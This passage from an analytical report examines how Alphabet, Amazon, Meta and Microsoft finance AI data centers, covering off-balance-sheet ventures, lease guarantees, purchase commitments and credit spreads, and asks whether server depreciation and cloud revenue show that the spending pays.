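Meta avoids a large payment during construction but will probably pay more over time. As a hypothetical example, suppose Meta rents both sites for 20 years, and the rent repays the outside investors' $32.8 billion with a return of 7% a year. Meta would pay them about $3.1 billion a year, or $62 billion in total. If Meta instead borrowed the $32.8 billion at 6% and repaid it over 20 years, it would pay about $2.9 billion a year. Outside investors usually want a higher return than Meta's bondholders because they take the additional risk of owning the buildings.

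That risk matters when Meta leaves. If the sites were then worth $21 billion less than the owners still needed to recover, the outside investors and their lenders would lose $16.8 billion and Meta would lose $4.2 billion. A short lease would leave outsiders with more of the risk, unless Meta had guaranteed the buildings' value. With a long lease, Meta would bear most of the loss by paying rent for space it didn't need.

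The ventures' own debt stays off Meta's balance sheet if Meta doesn't control the decisions that matter most to their results. Alphabet applies this test to the data center companies it rents from or supports. Meta would report its 20% stake as an investment and the future rent in a footnote until each lease begins. A reader who looked only at Meta's debt would miss most of the $41 billion, even though Meta's rent makes the projects possible.

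Besides bonds, technology companies are turning to infrastructure funds, private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) and special-purpose vehicles (companies that exist to own and finance a particular project), according to the research firm GlobalData, cited by Gibson (2026) in *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence*.

### Alphabet's guarantees for other tenants

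Alphabet also helps other companies rent data centers. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) describes guarantees under which Alphabet pays the rent if a tenant defaults and can then use the space itself or sublet it. A developer with a young AI company as its tenant can therefore borrow on Alphabet's credit.

The signed guarantees rose from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025 to $48.0 billion in September, and Alphabet has promised another $27.7 billion. It has also guaranteed $22.8 billion for its energy suppliers, mainly so they can order power equipment with long delivery times. Alphabet could have to pay up to $98.5 billion in total under these arrangements.

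In June, Alphabet had $43.8 billion of data center guarantees outstanding and recorded a liability of $815 million for their likely cost, less than 2% of the maximum it could owe. That estimate is reasonable if tenants fail one at a time, since Alphabet could put the space to use while capacity is short. But a fall in demand for AI could cause many tenants to fail together, when Alphabet also had spare space of its own.

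The companies Alphabet has promised to support include Crux AI, its joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Alphabet owns a minority stake in Crux AI and has promised it $10.0 billion of guarantees. Crux AI is also a customer, and Rijo reports that its contract accounts for $16.8 billion of Alphabet's backlog. If Crux AI failed, Alphabet could lose its investment and the expected revenue while having to pay the venture's rent.

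### Purchase commitments

A purchase commitment is a contract to buy something that the supplier has not delivered yet. The buyer doesn't record a debt until delivery, so these commitments appear in footnotes, like leases that haven't started. The companies calculate them differently, and Sean warns against adding them together. The table's figures are in billions of dollars and are from September, except for Microsoft's leases, which are from June.

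| Company | Purchase commitments | What the figure includes | Unstarted leases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 924.4 | open orders, and the maximum where supply terms can vary | 130.5 |
| Amazon | 159.6 for property and equipment, 94.8 for energy, content and software | minimum amounts, without orders it can generally cancel | 164.9 |
| Meta | 454.5 | only commitments it cannot cancel | 355.7 |
| Microsoft | no total published | – | 329.1 |

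Contracts with more than a year to run make up $802.1 billion of Alphabet's total. Most of that is long-term supply agreements, which reserve factory capacity for server parts and for the hardware Alphabet sells to customers. Most of the other $122 billion is open purchase orders. The $152 billion that Alphabet reports separately consists of leases that have not yet started and about $21 billion of other obligations.

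Alphabet could leave some contracts more easily than others. Its energy agreements run for as long as 26 years and generally require it to pay for a minimum amount of power, even if it uses less. It would owe a substantial fee for ending one early. The supply agreements may be more flexible. Where the price or volume can change, Alphabet counts the contractual maximum, so it could pay less than $924 billion without breaking any contract.

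The more immediate concern is the $213.4 billion that Alphabet must pay within twelve months, which exceeds the roughly $180 billion its operations generated over the past year. Some of the $213.4 billion will pay for hardware that Alphabet resells, but the rest helps explain why it raised so much money before needing it.

Meta has less freedom to change its plans. It can't cancel any of its $454.5 billion in commitments, which are mostly for rented cloud capacity, servers, networking equipment and energy. The total has nearly doubled from $237.7 billion in March, and $121.4 billion of it is due in 2027. Meta may also have to pay up to $14.7 billion for further cloud capacity, although that amount shrinks if the provider finds other customers.

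Amazon could reduce its spending more easily. Its firm commitments to buy property and equipment in 2027 come to $63.9 billion, less than a third of the $220 billion it expects to spend in 2026. Amazon therefore appears to have the legal right to cut much of its 2027 budget, though canceling orders would disappoint its cloud customers.

Microsoft doesn't publish a total for the equipment it has promised to buy, though it warns investors that it may have to sign long-term commitments to obtain scarce supplies. Its lease footnote does show large fixed obligations.

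### How lenders judge the risk

Lenders' concern shows most clearly in the price of credit default swaps, which insure bonds against default. After Alphabet's October results, the price of five-year insurance on its debt rose by as much as 5.3 basis points to 84, according to now財經's *Alphabet股價曾瀉逾13% AI風險敞口遠超1萬億美元*. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so insuring $10 million of Alphabet's debt cost $84,000 a year. Prices for Meta and Oracle were higher, at 116 and about 275 basis points, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

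Dividing the price of the insurance by the share of their money that bondholders would lose in a default gives a rough yearly chance of one. If they lost 60%, a common assumption, the chance would be 1.4% for Alphabet, 1.9% for Meta and 4.6% for Oracle. The true chances are probably lower, because the price also includes the sellers' compensation for taking the risk. Even so, investors consider Oracle much more likely to default than the other two.

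Bond investors have more reason than shareholders to worry about capital spending, because their interest payments stay the same however well the new data centers do. Gavan Nolan of S&P Global Market Intelligence said that shareholders could gain enormously if Alphabet's AI investments succeed, while bondholders would bear losses if things went badly, according to now財經.

On 5 November, the investment bank Jefferies wrote that the price of default insurance had clearly risen and the spread on corporate bonds had clearly widened, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). The spread is the extra interest a company pays compared with the government. Jefferies also saw signs that investors were becoming less willing to finance AI projects.

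Microsoft's bond sale a week earlier is some evidence for this. The spread on its existing bonds due in 2057 had widened by about 15 basis points during October, to 74 basis points, and it had to offer a spread of 95 basis points on its new 30-year bonds. Microsoft has the highest credit rating, AAA, yet the spread it first proposed for its 40-year bonds was about the same as on similar bonds from Alphabet and Amazon, which have lower ratings.

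But investors still ordered more than four times the amount of bonds on offer, according to *Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026). Investors often ask for more than they expect to receive, so real demand was probably smaller. The spread on the 10-year bonds was 65 basis points, compared with 85 when Microsoft last sold such bonds in 2017. The interest rate was much higher than the 3.3% Microsoft paid then, but only because the government's borrowing costs had risen.

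Microsoft can easily afford the debt. At 5.5%, the interest on $25 billion is about $1.4 billion a year, while its operations brought in $58 billion in the third quarter alone. Alphabet's interest expense rose to $1.3 billion in the second quarter from $0.3 billion a year earlier, but it earned $1.4 billion of interest on its cash and securities.

The credit rating agency Moody's confirmed Microsoft's top rating in August, with a stable outlook. It expects Microsoft's revenue to grow 18% to 19% a year over the next couple of years and counts the company's relationship with OpenAI among its strengths. That relationship would be less of a strength if OpenAI couldn't pay for the computing power it has ordered, but Microsoft has many other sources of income.

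Developers are more exposed because they often depend on a few tenants and may need to replace their loans before a building has paid for itself. GlobalData warns that refinancing could become harder if demand slows or equipment becomes obsolete sooner than expected. A developer with a five-year loan on a building that takes 15 years to pay off would have to refinance at least twice, possibly while its tenant was trying to get out of the lease.

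## How does the spending reach reported profits?

A server's cost reduces a company's profit through depreciation, usually in equal yearly charges over the server's useful life, whether the company paid with cash, bonds or new shares. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to expenses if its useful life is four years and $5,000 a year if it is eight. The charges start when the equipment is ready for use, so a half-built data center doesn't lower profit yet.

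### One quarter of Alphabet's spending

Alphabet said, in remarks quoted by Fitzgerald, that servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 and generally have useful lives of six years. If that share applied to all $51.4 billion of the quarter's capex, the equipment would total $33.4 billion. Depreciation would be about $5.6 billion a year over six years, or about $8.4 billion a year over four. The shorter life would lower annual pre-tax profit by $2.8 billion for the first four years, but total depreciation would be the same because there would be no charge in the fifth and sixth years. The other $18 billion, for data centers with lives of seven to 40 years, would add only about $0.7 billion a year if depreciated over 25 years.

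According to Rijo, Alphabet's total depreciation in that quarter was $8.4 billion, about a sixth of its capex. The new equipment alone will add about $1.4 billion to depreciation each quarter until 2032.

Alphabet's depreciation would keep rising even if its spending stopped growing. If it bought $33.4 billion of equipment every quarter, the quarterly charge on that equipment would climb for six years until it also reached $33.4 billion, four times Alphabet's total depreciation now. Without more revenue or savings elsewhere, the increase would reduce quarterly operating income by more than 60% from the third quarter's $40.6 billion.

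### How long the companies expect servers to last

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all extended the accounting lives of their servers from three or four years to six in the first half of the 2020s, according to the technology analysts at theCUBE Research. Amazon has since partly reversed its extension.

| Company | Useful life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | six years | longer, early 2020s |
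| Amazon | five or six years | shorter for some equipment, January 2025 |
| Meta | five and a half years for most | longer, January 2025 |
| Microsoft | six years | longer, early 2020s |

Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* lists how each change to the useful lives of Amazon's equipment affected its profit. Lengthening server lives from four years to five in 2022, along with a similar change for networking equipment, cut that year's depreciation by $3.6 billion. Going from five years to six in 2024 cut it by $3.2 billion. In 2025, Amazon went back to five years for some of its equipment, citing faster progress in technology, particularly AI. That added $1.4 billion to depreciation and took $1.0 billion off net income, which Amazon reported as $77.7 billion for the year.

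Meta, by contrast, assumed longer useful lives for its equipment at the same time, which cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised net income by $2.59 billion, according to Hudson Labs. Critics see the contrast as a sign that managers choose whatever life suits their profits. Cooper (2026) disagrees in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, because accounting rules define useful life as the time a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies can correctly assign different lives to the same chip. That explains why Meta and Amazon might differ, but not why Meta expected its equipment to last longer just as new AI chips were arriving faster.

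### The dispute over overstated profits

The best-known critic is Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short*. In late 2025 he called the longer useful lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. According to The National Law Review, he assumes that companies will replace the hardware every two to three years. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because that is how long they have seen them last. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Nvidia and Microsoft both benefit if investors accept the longer lives.

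Another critic, Brightman, quoted by Fortune (2026), counts a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, its running costs and a return on the money invested. This test is too strict for measuring useful life, because a company can't get the purchase price back by switching the chip off and should keep using it as long as the revenue exceeds the running costs. A chip that fails Brightman's test may have been a bad investment and still have a useful life of six years.

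Rajgopal makes the same distinction. Even if a chip still works after six years, buying it may not have been worthwhile, and equal yearly charges may not have been the right way to spread its cost.

### Do old chips still work, and do customers still pay for them?

AI chips seldom need replacing because of faults. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces the often-quoted failure rate of 9% a year to Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Faults in GPUs and their memory interrupted the training 220 times in 54 days, but most GPU memory errors need only a software repair and a restart. Over two and a half years, the US supercomputing center NCSA replaced only 0.36% a year of its A100s, the generation before the H100. The rate for H100s was 0.82%, but it is based on two replacements in five months, so it is weak evidence of how often chips will need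 replacing in their fifth or sixth year.

Cloud companies have also kept old chips in service for a long time. Google Cloud shut down its last P100 machines in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 eight years after its launch. These figures overstate how long a typical card was in use, because the companies probably kept buying each model for some time after it launched.

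Burry has a stronger case on the price of renting a chip. The table gives Zeoli's figures for one H100. A spot price is the price of renting without a long contract.

| Date | Price per hour | Type of rental |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | over $8.00 | – |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract |
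| September 2026 | $2.75 | spot |

The rent fell by about two thirds in three years, even after the recovery in 2026. Rent for the older A100 has fallen further, from $4.10 an hour when AWS launched it in 2020 to between $1.02 and $1.58. But power and space for an A100 cost only about $0.40 an hour, so it still pays to run one. If rents keep falling at the past rate of 18% a year, even the lowest of those rents would take almost five years to reach $0.40. In August, CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, signed a contract for A100s that runs to 2029.

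This is good evidence against a life of two or three years, but the 2026 prices reflect a shortage. Amy Hood cited spot prices on Microsoft's July call as a sign that demand exceeded supply. If supply caught up, rents for the oldest chips would probably fall first, since newer ones do more work with the same electricity. The $0.40 also excludes what a newer chip could earn in the same space. Where a data center can't get more power, replacing a working A100 may be the only way to add computing capacity.

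### Why equal yearly charges flatter a growing company

Zeoli thinks that six years is a reasonable life for the chips, but that equal annual charges suit them poorly because they earn most of their money early. He takes an H100 that cost $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network, and assumes it runs 70% of the time. The table compares the cash it earns after running costs with two ways of spreading the $40,000 over six years. The front-loaded method charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21 in the sixth.

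| Year | Cash earned | Equal charge | Front-loaded charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $6,667 | $11,429 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $6,667 | $9,524 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,667 | $7,619 |
| 4 | about $12,000 | $6,667 | $5,714 |
| 5 | about $12,000 | $6,667 | $3,810 |
| 6 | about $12,000 | $6,667 | $1,905 |

With equal charges, the chip's profit falls from about $25,800 in the first year to $5,300 in the last. A company that keeps doubling its purchases mostly owns newer chips, so its profit margin is higher than it will be when growth stops. In Zeoli's model, equal charges amount to 29% of the cash from a fleet growing 75% a year, but 40% of the cash from one that isn't growing. But his example relies on the exceptional rents of 2023, and the effect would be smaller for chips whose rent falls more slowly.

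Falling rents don't automatically lead to a write-down either. Rajgopal explains that under US rules, a company writes equipment down only if the cash it expects from using and selling the equipment is less than the equipment's remaining book value. Companies usually test whole groups of assets together, so profitable new chips can make up for old ones that earn little.

Cooper is more worried about two other US rules. Companies don't have to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately, although international rules require it, so the early charges on AI infrastructure may be too low even if the estimated lives are realistic. And when a company changes its estimate of an asset's useful life, it applies the new estimate only to future years.

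This makes a late correction expensive. After two years, Alphabet would have $22.3 billion of its $33.4 billion of equipment left to depreciate. If it then cut the equipment's estimated life from six years to four, it would charge $11.1 billion in each of the two remaining years, twice the original annual amount. A company that scraps equipment early must write off the remaining cost at once. Amazon recorded about $920 million of such charges and related costs when it shortened its server lives.

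### How much profit depends on the estimate

Outsiders can't calculate the exact effect of shorter lives because the companies don't publish the age and cost of their chips, but they can estimate a rough upper limit for Alphabet. If all of its $8.4 billion of depreciation in the third quarter had been for equipment with a six-year life, using a four-year life from the start would have added at most half, or $4.2 billion, and reduced operating income by about 10%. The true effect would be smaller because some of the depreciation is for buildings.

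The effect will grow as newer equipment enters the accounts. The next table assumes that the four companies spend 60% of about $730 billion on equipment in 2026, spread evenly over the year. It leaves out purchases in other years. Figures are in billions of dollars.

| Useful life | Depreciation per full year | Extra depreciation, 2026–2028, compared with six years |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | 73 | – |
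| Five years | 88 | 37 |
| Four years | 110 | 91 |
| Three years | 146 | 183 |

If chips last three years, Burry's $176 billion estimate of understated depreciation is probably too low, because four companies' 2026 purchases alone would account for more than that. But three years is an unlikely average, given the A100's rental prices and how long older chips have stayed in service. A five-year life, which theCUBE Research expects the industry to adopt, would reduce the companies' profits by about a fifth as much as a three-year life would. The reduction would be noticeable, but the companies would still be profitable.

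### Depreciation and margins in 2026

The four companies' combined depreciation nearly doubled in two years to about $116 billion a year by June, according to an estimate reported in 李's *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*. So far, other savings and higher sales have offset much of the increase. AWS is the clearest case, as Hudson Labs' January to March figures show.

| AWS, January–March | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
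|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $25.0 billion | $29.3 billion | $37.6 billion |
| Depreciation and amortization | $2.8 billion | $4.4 billion | $7.3 billion |
| Share of revenue | 11% | 15% | 19% |
| Operating margin | 37.6% | 39.5% | 37.7% |

AWS's depreciation was eight cents more per dollar of revenue than two years before, but its operating margin was the same, so it must have cut its other costs by about as much relative to revenue. Amazon (2026) reported that company-wide operating income rose 43% in the second quarter while sales rose 20%. This raised the company's operating margin from about 11.5% to 13.7%.

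At Microsoft, AI infrastructure helped push down the cloud business's gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) to 65% in April to June. The company's operating margin still rose slightly to 45%, because revenue grew 18% and operating expenses only 10%. Hood expects the operating margin to fall by less than a point in the fiscal year to June 2027. For July to September, she forecast direct cost growth of 23% to 24% and revenue growth of 16% to 17%. Microsoft can't make up for that gap indefinitely by holding down other expenses.

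Alphabet's depreciation rose 49% in the third quarter, while revenue rose 25% to $127.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Net income fell 24%, mainly because of losses on investments. The operating margin rose to 31.8%, but excluding the previous year's European fine and the $1.0 billion that Rijo reports Alphabet recorded for two new ones, it fell from about 34% to 32.6%. Depreciation's share of revenue rose by about 1.1 percentage points, enough to account for most of that drop. Google Cloud's operating margin rose from about 24% to 36%, so the decline came from the rest of the company.

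## Does Google Cloud's growth show that AI spending pays?

Google Cloud's results are the best evidence so far that customers will pay more for AI computing than it costs to supply. They are weaker evidence about the $725 billion plan, because much of the revenue came from equipment Alphabet bought before 2026.

On Alphabet's April call, executives reported that Google Cloud's quarterly revenue had passed $20 billion for the first time, up 63% from a year earlier, and that its operating income had tripled to $6.6 billion. The backlog, or contracted revenue not yet earned, had nearly doubled in three months from $240 billion to $462 billion, with just over half due within 24 months.

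Growth has sped up since then. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars. The 2025 backlog comes from SiliconANGLE (2025), and the second-quarter figures from S&P Global and Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. The latest figures come from Xinhua and AlphaSense's summary of the October call, *Alphabet Inc Earnings* (2026).

| Google Cloud | Revenue | Growth over a year | Operating income | Operating margin | Backlog |
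|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 15.2 | 35% | 3.6 | 23.7% | 155 |
| January–March 2026 | 20.0 | 63% | 6.6 | 32.9% | 462 |
| April–June 2026 | 24.8 | 82% | 8.8 | 35.6% | 514 |
| July–September 2026 | 30.7 | 103% | 11.1 | 36.2% | 561 |

Google Cloud's quarterly revenue rose by $15.6 billion over the year to the third quarter, and its operating income rose by $7.5 billion, or 48 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. That is the profit after deducting depreciation, because Alphabet charges each business for the servers and data centers it uses.

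A rough calculation suggests that the earlier spending has paid well. The increase in Cloud's operating income is worth $30 billion a year, and Alphabet's entire capital spending in 2025 was $91.4 billion. Even if all of that had gone to Cloud, the return would be 33% a year before tax. Adding the $80.6 billion from the first half of 2026 lowers the return to about 18%. These figures understate the return by charging Cloud for data centers that Search, YouTube and Google's researchers also use. But some of the extra profit may have come from software or acquisitions rather than new equipment.

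It is too early to tell whether most of the 2026 spending will pay off. Alphabet (2026) reported $108.6 billion of property that was not yet in service, and so not yet earning revenue, at the end of March, up from $78.6 billion three months earlier.

### Growth at AWS and Azure

AWS is growing more slowly than Google Cloud, but from a larger base. Its revenue rose 28% to $37.6 billion in January to March, which Amazon called AWS's fastest growth in 15 quarters. The increase was $8.3 billion, compared with $7.8 billion at Google Cloud.

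Azure grew 40% in the January to March quarter and 43% in the next. Microsoft says Azure's revenue rose 41% to more than $100 billion in the year to June, which is an increase of about $29 billion. Herrera reported in October that Microsoft's cloud growth had accelerated again.

Google Cloud is therefore not growing mainly by taking customers from the other two large cloud providers. The whole cloud market grew 35% in the first quarter, its fastest rate since 2021, according to Synergy Research Group figures in Bisnow's *Wall Street Celebrates Big Tech's AI Growth* (2026). In 2021, the market was 40% of its current size.

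The profit figures are less uniform. AWS's operating income rose 23% in the first quarter to $14.2 billion, more slowly than its revenue. Google Cloud was the only one of the three whose margin widened, and part of that gain was catching up from a margin far below AWS's a year earlier. Now that their margins are close, Google Cloud will probably have to rely on revenue growth rather than a higher margin to keep increasing its profit.

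### What counts as cloud revenue

Google Cloud's revenue includes Workspace, the company's office software, along with ordinary computing, storage, databases and security. Since March it has also included sales from Wiz, a security company Google bought. The purchase added revenue without any capital spending on data centers, although Ashkenazi expected it to lower Cloud's margin by a few percentage points for the rest of 2026.

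AI still accounts for most of the acceleration. Ashkenazi said in April that AI products had contributed more to Cloud's growth than anything else. In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said revenue from products built on Google's generative AI models had grown nearly 800%. He gave no starting amount, so revenue could have risen from $100 million to $900 million or from $1 billion to $9 billion.

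AI also increases sales of other cloud services. Amazon reported this at AWS, and Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, described the same pattern in October. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, quotes him as saying that customers who used Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for businesses, a year earlier had more than quadrupled their spending. Companies that were only experimenting would be unlikely to increase their spending that much, but the increase doesn't prove that customers are earning the money back.

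Sales of systems built with TPUs, Google's AI chips, make the latest growth rate harder to interpret. Until 2026, customers could only rent the chips, but some now buy complete systems for their own data centers. Google earns revenue from a rented chip for as long as the customer keeps it, but records most of the revenue from a sale when it ships the hardware. In April, Ashkenazi expected only a small part of the sales revenue in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027. By October, Alphabet was calling this revenue "a meaningful contributor" to Cloud's growth.

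Alphabet didn't say how much revenue came from TPU systems in the third quarter, but $3.1 billion would be enough to explain Cloud's entire acceleration, from 82% growth in the second quarter to 103% in the third. Kurian said that growth without these sales was "very, very strong". Even 82% would be exceptional for a business of this size, but 103% is a poor guide to how fast the rental business is growing.

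### AI costs outside the Cloud segment

Google Cloud's profit leaves out the cost of developing the Gemini models it sells. Alphabet centralizes some of its AI research, including frontier model development, and reports the cost under "Alphabet-level activities", according to its annual report for 2025. The operating loss in that category rose from $3.0 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Alphabet (2026). That increase offset more than half of the $4.4 billion rise in Cloud's operating income.

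The loss had reached $7.7 billion by the third quarter. Charging all of it to Cloud would be unfair, because Search and the Gemini app use the same models. The next table shows how Cloud's third-quarter result would change with different shares of the cost.

| Share charged to Cloud | Cloud operating income | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| None, as reported | $11.1 billion | 36% |
| 24%, Cloud's share of Alphabet's revenue | $9.3 billion | 30% |
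| Half | $7.3 billion | 24% |
| All | $3.4 billion | 11% |

Google Cloud would have made a profit in every case, but its margin could be excellent or ordinary depending on an allocation that Alphabet doesn't publish. The segment's profit also excludes interest on the bonds that help pay for the data centers.

Pichai said Cloud revenue would have been higher with more capacity, which supports the case that demand is real, but he did not say by how much. A shortage also helps Google charge high prices and keep its servers busy, so some of the 36% margin could disappear once supply catches up with demand.

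### What the backlog adds

Google Cloud's September backlog equals about four and a half years of revenue at the current pace. Alphabet expects to earn just over 55% of it within 24 months, or about $154 billion a year, according to AlphaSense. That is 26% more than Cloud's current $123 billion a year, so existing contracts alone should keep revenue growing for two years if the customers pay and Alphabet delivers.

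Growth in the backlog has slowed, from $222 billion in the first quarter to $52 billion in the second and $47 billion in the third. The first-quarter jump included orders for TPU systems. Alphabet also began counting contracts of a year or less, but these added only about $7.3 billion.

Alphabet excludes contracts that customers can cancel from its backlog, which makes the backlog more reliable than a sales forecast. But a binding contract is worth little if the customer runs out of money. Alphabet also has to build or rent the capacity before it can earn the revenue, and the backlog doesn't show how much of that revenue will be profit.

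### How much depends on OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft's backlog shows the dependence most clearly. It reached $678 billion in June, up 84% from a year earlier, but grew only 25% excluding OpenAI. Those two rates imply that OpenAI accounted for at least $217 billion, or 32% of the backlog. The exact share depends on how much OpenAI had already ordered by June 2025.

Bisnow reported in the spring that nearly 45% of Microsoft's cloud revenue over two quarters came from OpenAI. That figure is almost certainly OpenAI's share of the backlog. A revenue share that high would conflict with Hood's statement that nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue, which was $214 billion in the year to June, came from customers other than frontier labs. She also said that those customers provided all of the growth in the backlog since March.

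Hood's reply shows that Microsoft's cloud business did not depend mainly on the labs that year. Azure may have depended on them more, because the $214 billion in cloud revenue also includes Microsoft's office software and other online applications. The labs' share, slightly more than 10%, is at least $21 billion. If they spent it all on Azure, they provided about a fifth of Azure's revenue. Their share will rise if OpenAI takes what it has ordered. About 70% of Microsoft's backlog is due more than a year from now, and that part more than doubled over the year.

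Amazon and Alphabet disclose less about their cloud customers. Bisnow notes that Amazon has not disclosed how its cloud demand divides between AI labs and other customers, although it has signed deals worth about $100 billion or more with both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has committed to about two gigawatts of computing on Amazon's Trainium chips, starting in 2027, and Anthropic will secure up to five gigawatts. Alphabet's first-quarter filing gives the total backlog but does not break it down by customer.

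Google has a growing number of other AI customers. Haranas reports that more than 100 significant customers use its TPUs, including banks, trading firms and labs. Around 75 customers had each used at least 10 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, over the past year, up from 35 in April. Apple is also using TPUs to train its own models, and it can pay for them whether or not investors keep funding AI labs. But Google could still depend heavily on a few customers, since one lab can order more than hundreds of ordinary businesses combined.

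The labs' ability to pay was already in doubt in the spring. Bisnow cited reports that OpenAI had missed its internal revenue targets and that its growth had slowed sharply in late 2025. OpenAI had also backed out of several data center deals. If it bought at least $217 billion of computing from Microsoft over five years, it would have to pay about $43 billion a year, on top of what it owes Amazon and others. It would need far more revenue or continued support from investors.

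David Guarino, who leads data center research at the property analysts Green Street, told Bisnow that the failure of either lab would have "very bad implications for AI as a whole". He wasn't particularly worried, because both have "very deep pockets" and the cloud companies have strong reasons to keep them in business. A rescue would prevent a sudden collapse in orders, but it would make cloud revenue weaker evidence that AI spending pays, because the cloud companies would be funding their own customers' purchases.

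### When a cloud company invests in its customer

Some of this circular funding already exists. Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for shares in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on the same company's computing. The cloud company records the shares as an asset, not an expense, and records the $10 billion it gets back as revenue. If the computing costs $6.5 billion to supply, its operating income rises by $3.5 billion.

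In cash terms, the company has exchanged $6.5 billion of computing for the shares. That may be a good bargain if the lab succeeds. If the lab fails, the company writes off $10 billion, but the loss appears below operating income, and the $3.5 billion of operating profit stays in earlier years' accounts. The cloud business would look profitable even though the company had lost $6.5 billion overall.

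The arrangement is less suspicious when the lab has paying customers, because the investment then lets it buy computing before those customers pay. The investment also gives the cloud company a stake in the lab and, often, a large customer for its chips. Outsiders usually can't tell whether revenue or investors' money paid for the computing, because both go into the same accounts.

As of March, Alphabet had promised $10 billion to one private company, which it did not name, and up to $30 billion more if the company meets targets by 2030. Even if that company is a lab and spends all of it with Google, $40 billion would cover only 7% of Google Cloud's September backlog. Crux AI, the joint venture with Blackstone, accounts for another 3% of Alphabet's total. Direct circular funding of this size can't explain most of Google Cloud's orders. The larger risk is that the labs depend on outside investors,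 who could stop funding them at any time.

### Gains on stakes in the labs

Cloud companies also record paper profits when the value of a lab they own part of rises. Under US rules, a company can value a stake in a private business at its original cost until someone buys similar shares at a different price, and then it must adjust the value. A funding round at a higher price therefore produces a gain even if the company sells nothing. Companies report these gains outside operating income, so the gains don't inflate the profits of AWS or Google Cloud.

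The table compares some of the gains in 2026 with operating income in the same quarter, in billions of dollars.

| Company and quarter | Gain or loss on stakes | Main source | Operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, January–March | +36.9 | private companies | 39.7 |
| Amazon, January–March | +16.8 | Anthropic | 23.9 |
| Amazon, April–June | +53.4 | Anthropic | about 27 |
| Microsoft, April–June | +3.2 | Anthropic | about 40 |
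| Alphabet, July–September | −8.7 | SpaceX | 40.6 |

Amazon's net income rose 77% in the first quarter. Without the Anthropic gain, and assuming tax at the 21% federal rate, it would have been about $17 billion, almost the same as a year earlier. Operating income, the better measure of how Amazon's businesses were doing, still rose 30%.

Alphabet's first-quarter gain was almost entirely unrealized. By the end of March, Alphabet valued a group of private stakes at $101.3 billion, having paid $29.5 billion for them. Such gains can reverse. Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that a loss on SpaceX reduced third-quarter earnings by 55 cents a share. She quotes the analyst Luke Lango, who called the loss "accounting noise", but if he is right, the much larger gains earlier in the year were noise too.

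A fall in the value of Anthropic or OpenAI would be more serious for the cloud companies than the loss on SpaceX. It would reduce the value of their stakes and make it harder for the labs to raise the money they need to pay for computing. Investing in a large customer therefore adds to the risk of depending on that customer.

### Meta's return from advertising

Meta's return has come mainly through advertising. AI can increase this revenue by choosing content that keeps people on an app longer and predicting which ads each person is likely to respond to. Advertisers then get more sales for their money and are willing to pay more. Meta's revenue rose 33% in the first quarter of 2026 and 26% in the third, which is very fast for a company of its size.

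It is hard to know how much of that growth AI caused. Meta would have sold more advertising in a growing economy anyway, and it was using AI to select advertisements long before the current spending began. Measuring the effect would require experiments that compare similar advertisers with and without the new systems, and the extra revenue would then have to be weighed against the cost of the computing. Revenue growth alone can't show that Meta needed to raise its quarterly capital spending by more than 75% from the first quarter to the third, when growth was slowing.

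There is some evidence that AI improves Google's advertising business. Its chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said in April that Gemini was making advertisements in services such as Maps and Discover nearly 10% more relevant. More than 30% of customers' spending on Search went through campaigns that use AI, and he said these advertisers got more sales for the same money. He also cited Hilton, which got a third more clicks in one region for a fifth of the spending. Google chose that example, so the result may not be typical.

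Growth in Google's Search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. In the third quarter, paid clicks rose 8% and the average price of a click rose 4%, according to Rijo. Schindler attributed the third-quarter slowdown mostly to exchange rates. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors told investors that the fear was of AI "cannibalizing the franchise", meaning people might get answers from AI without clicking on ads. But Pichai said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years.

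Search matters more to the overall return than Cloud's growth rate suggests. Google's advertising and other consumer services earned $39.2 billion in operating income in the third quarter, three and a half times as much as Cloud. If AI raised or lowered that income by a fifth, the change would be larger than the increase in Cloud's operating income from a year earlier. A gain would be much harder to identify in the accounts than a signed cloud contract.

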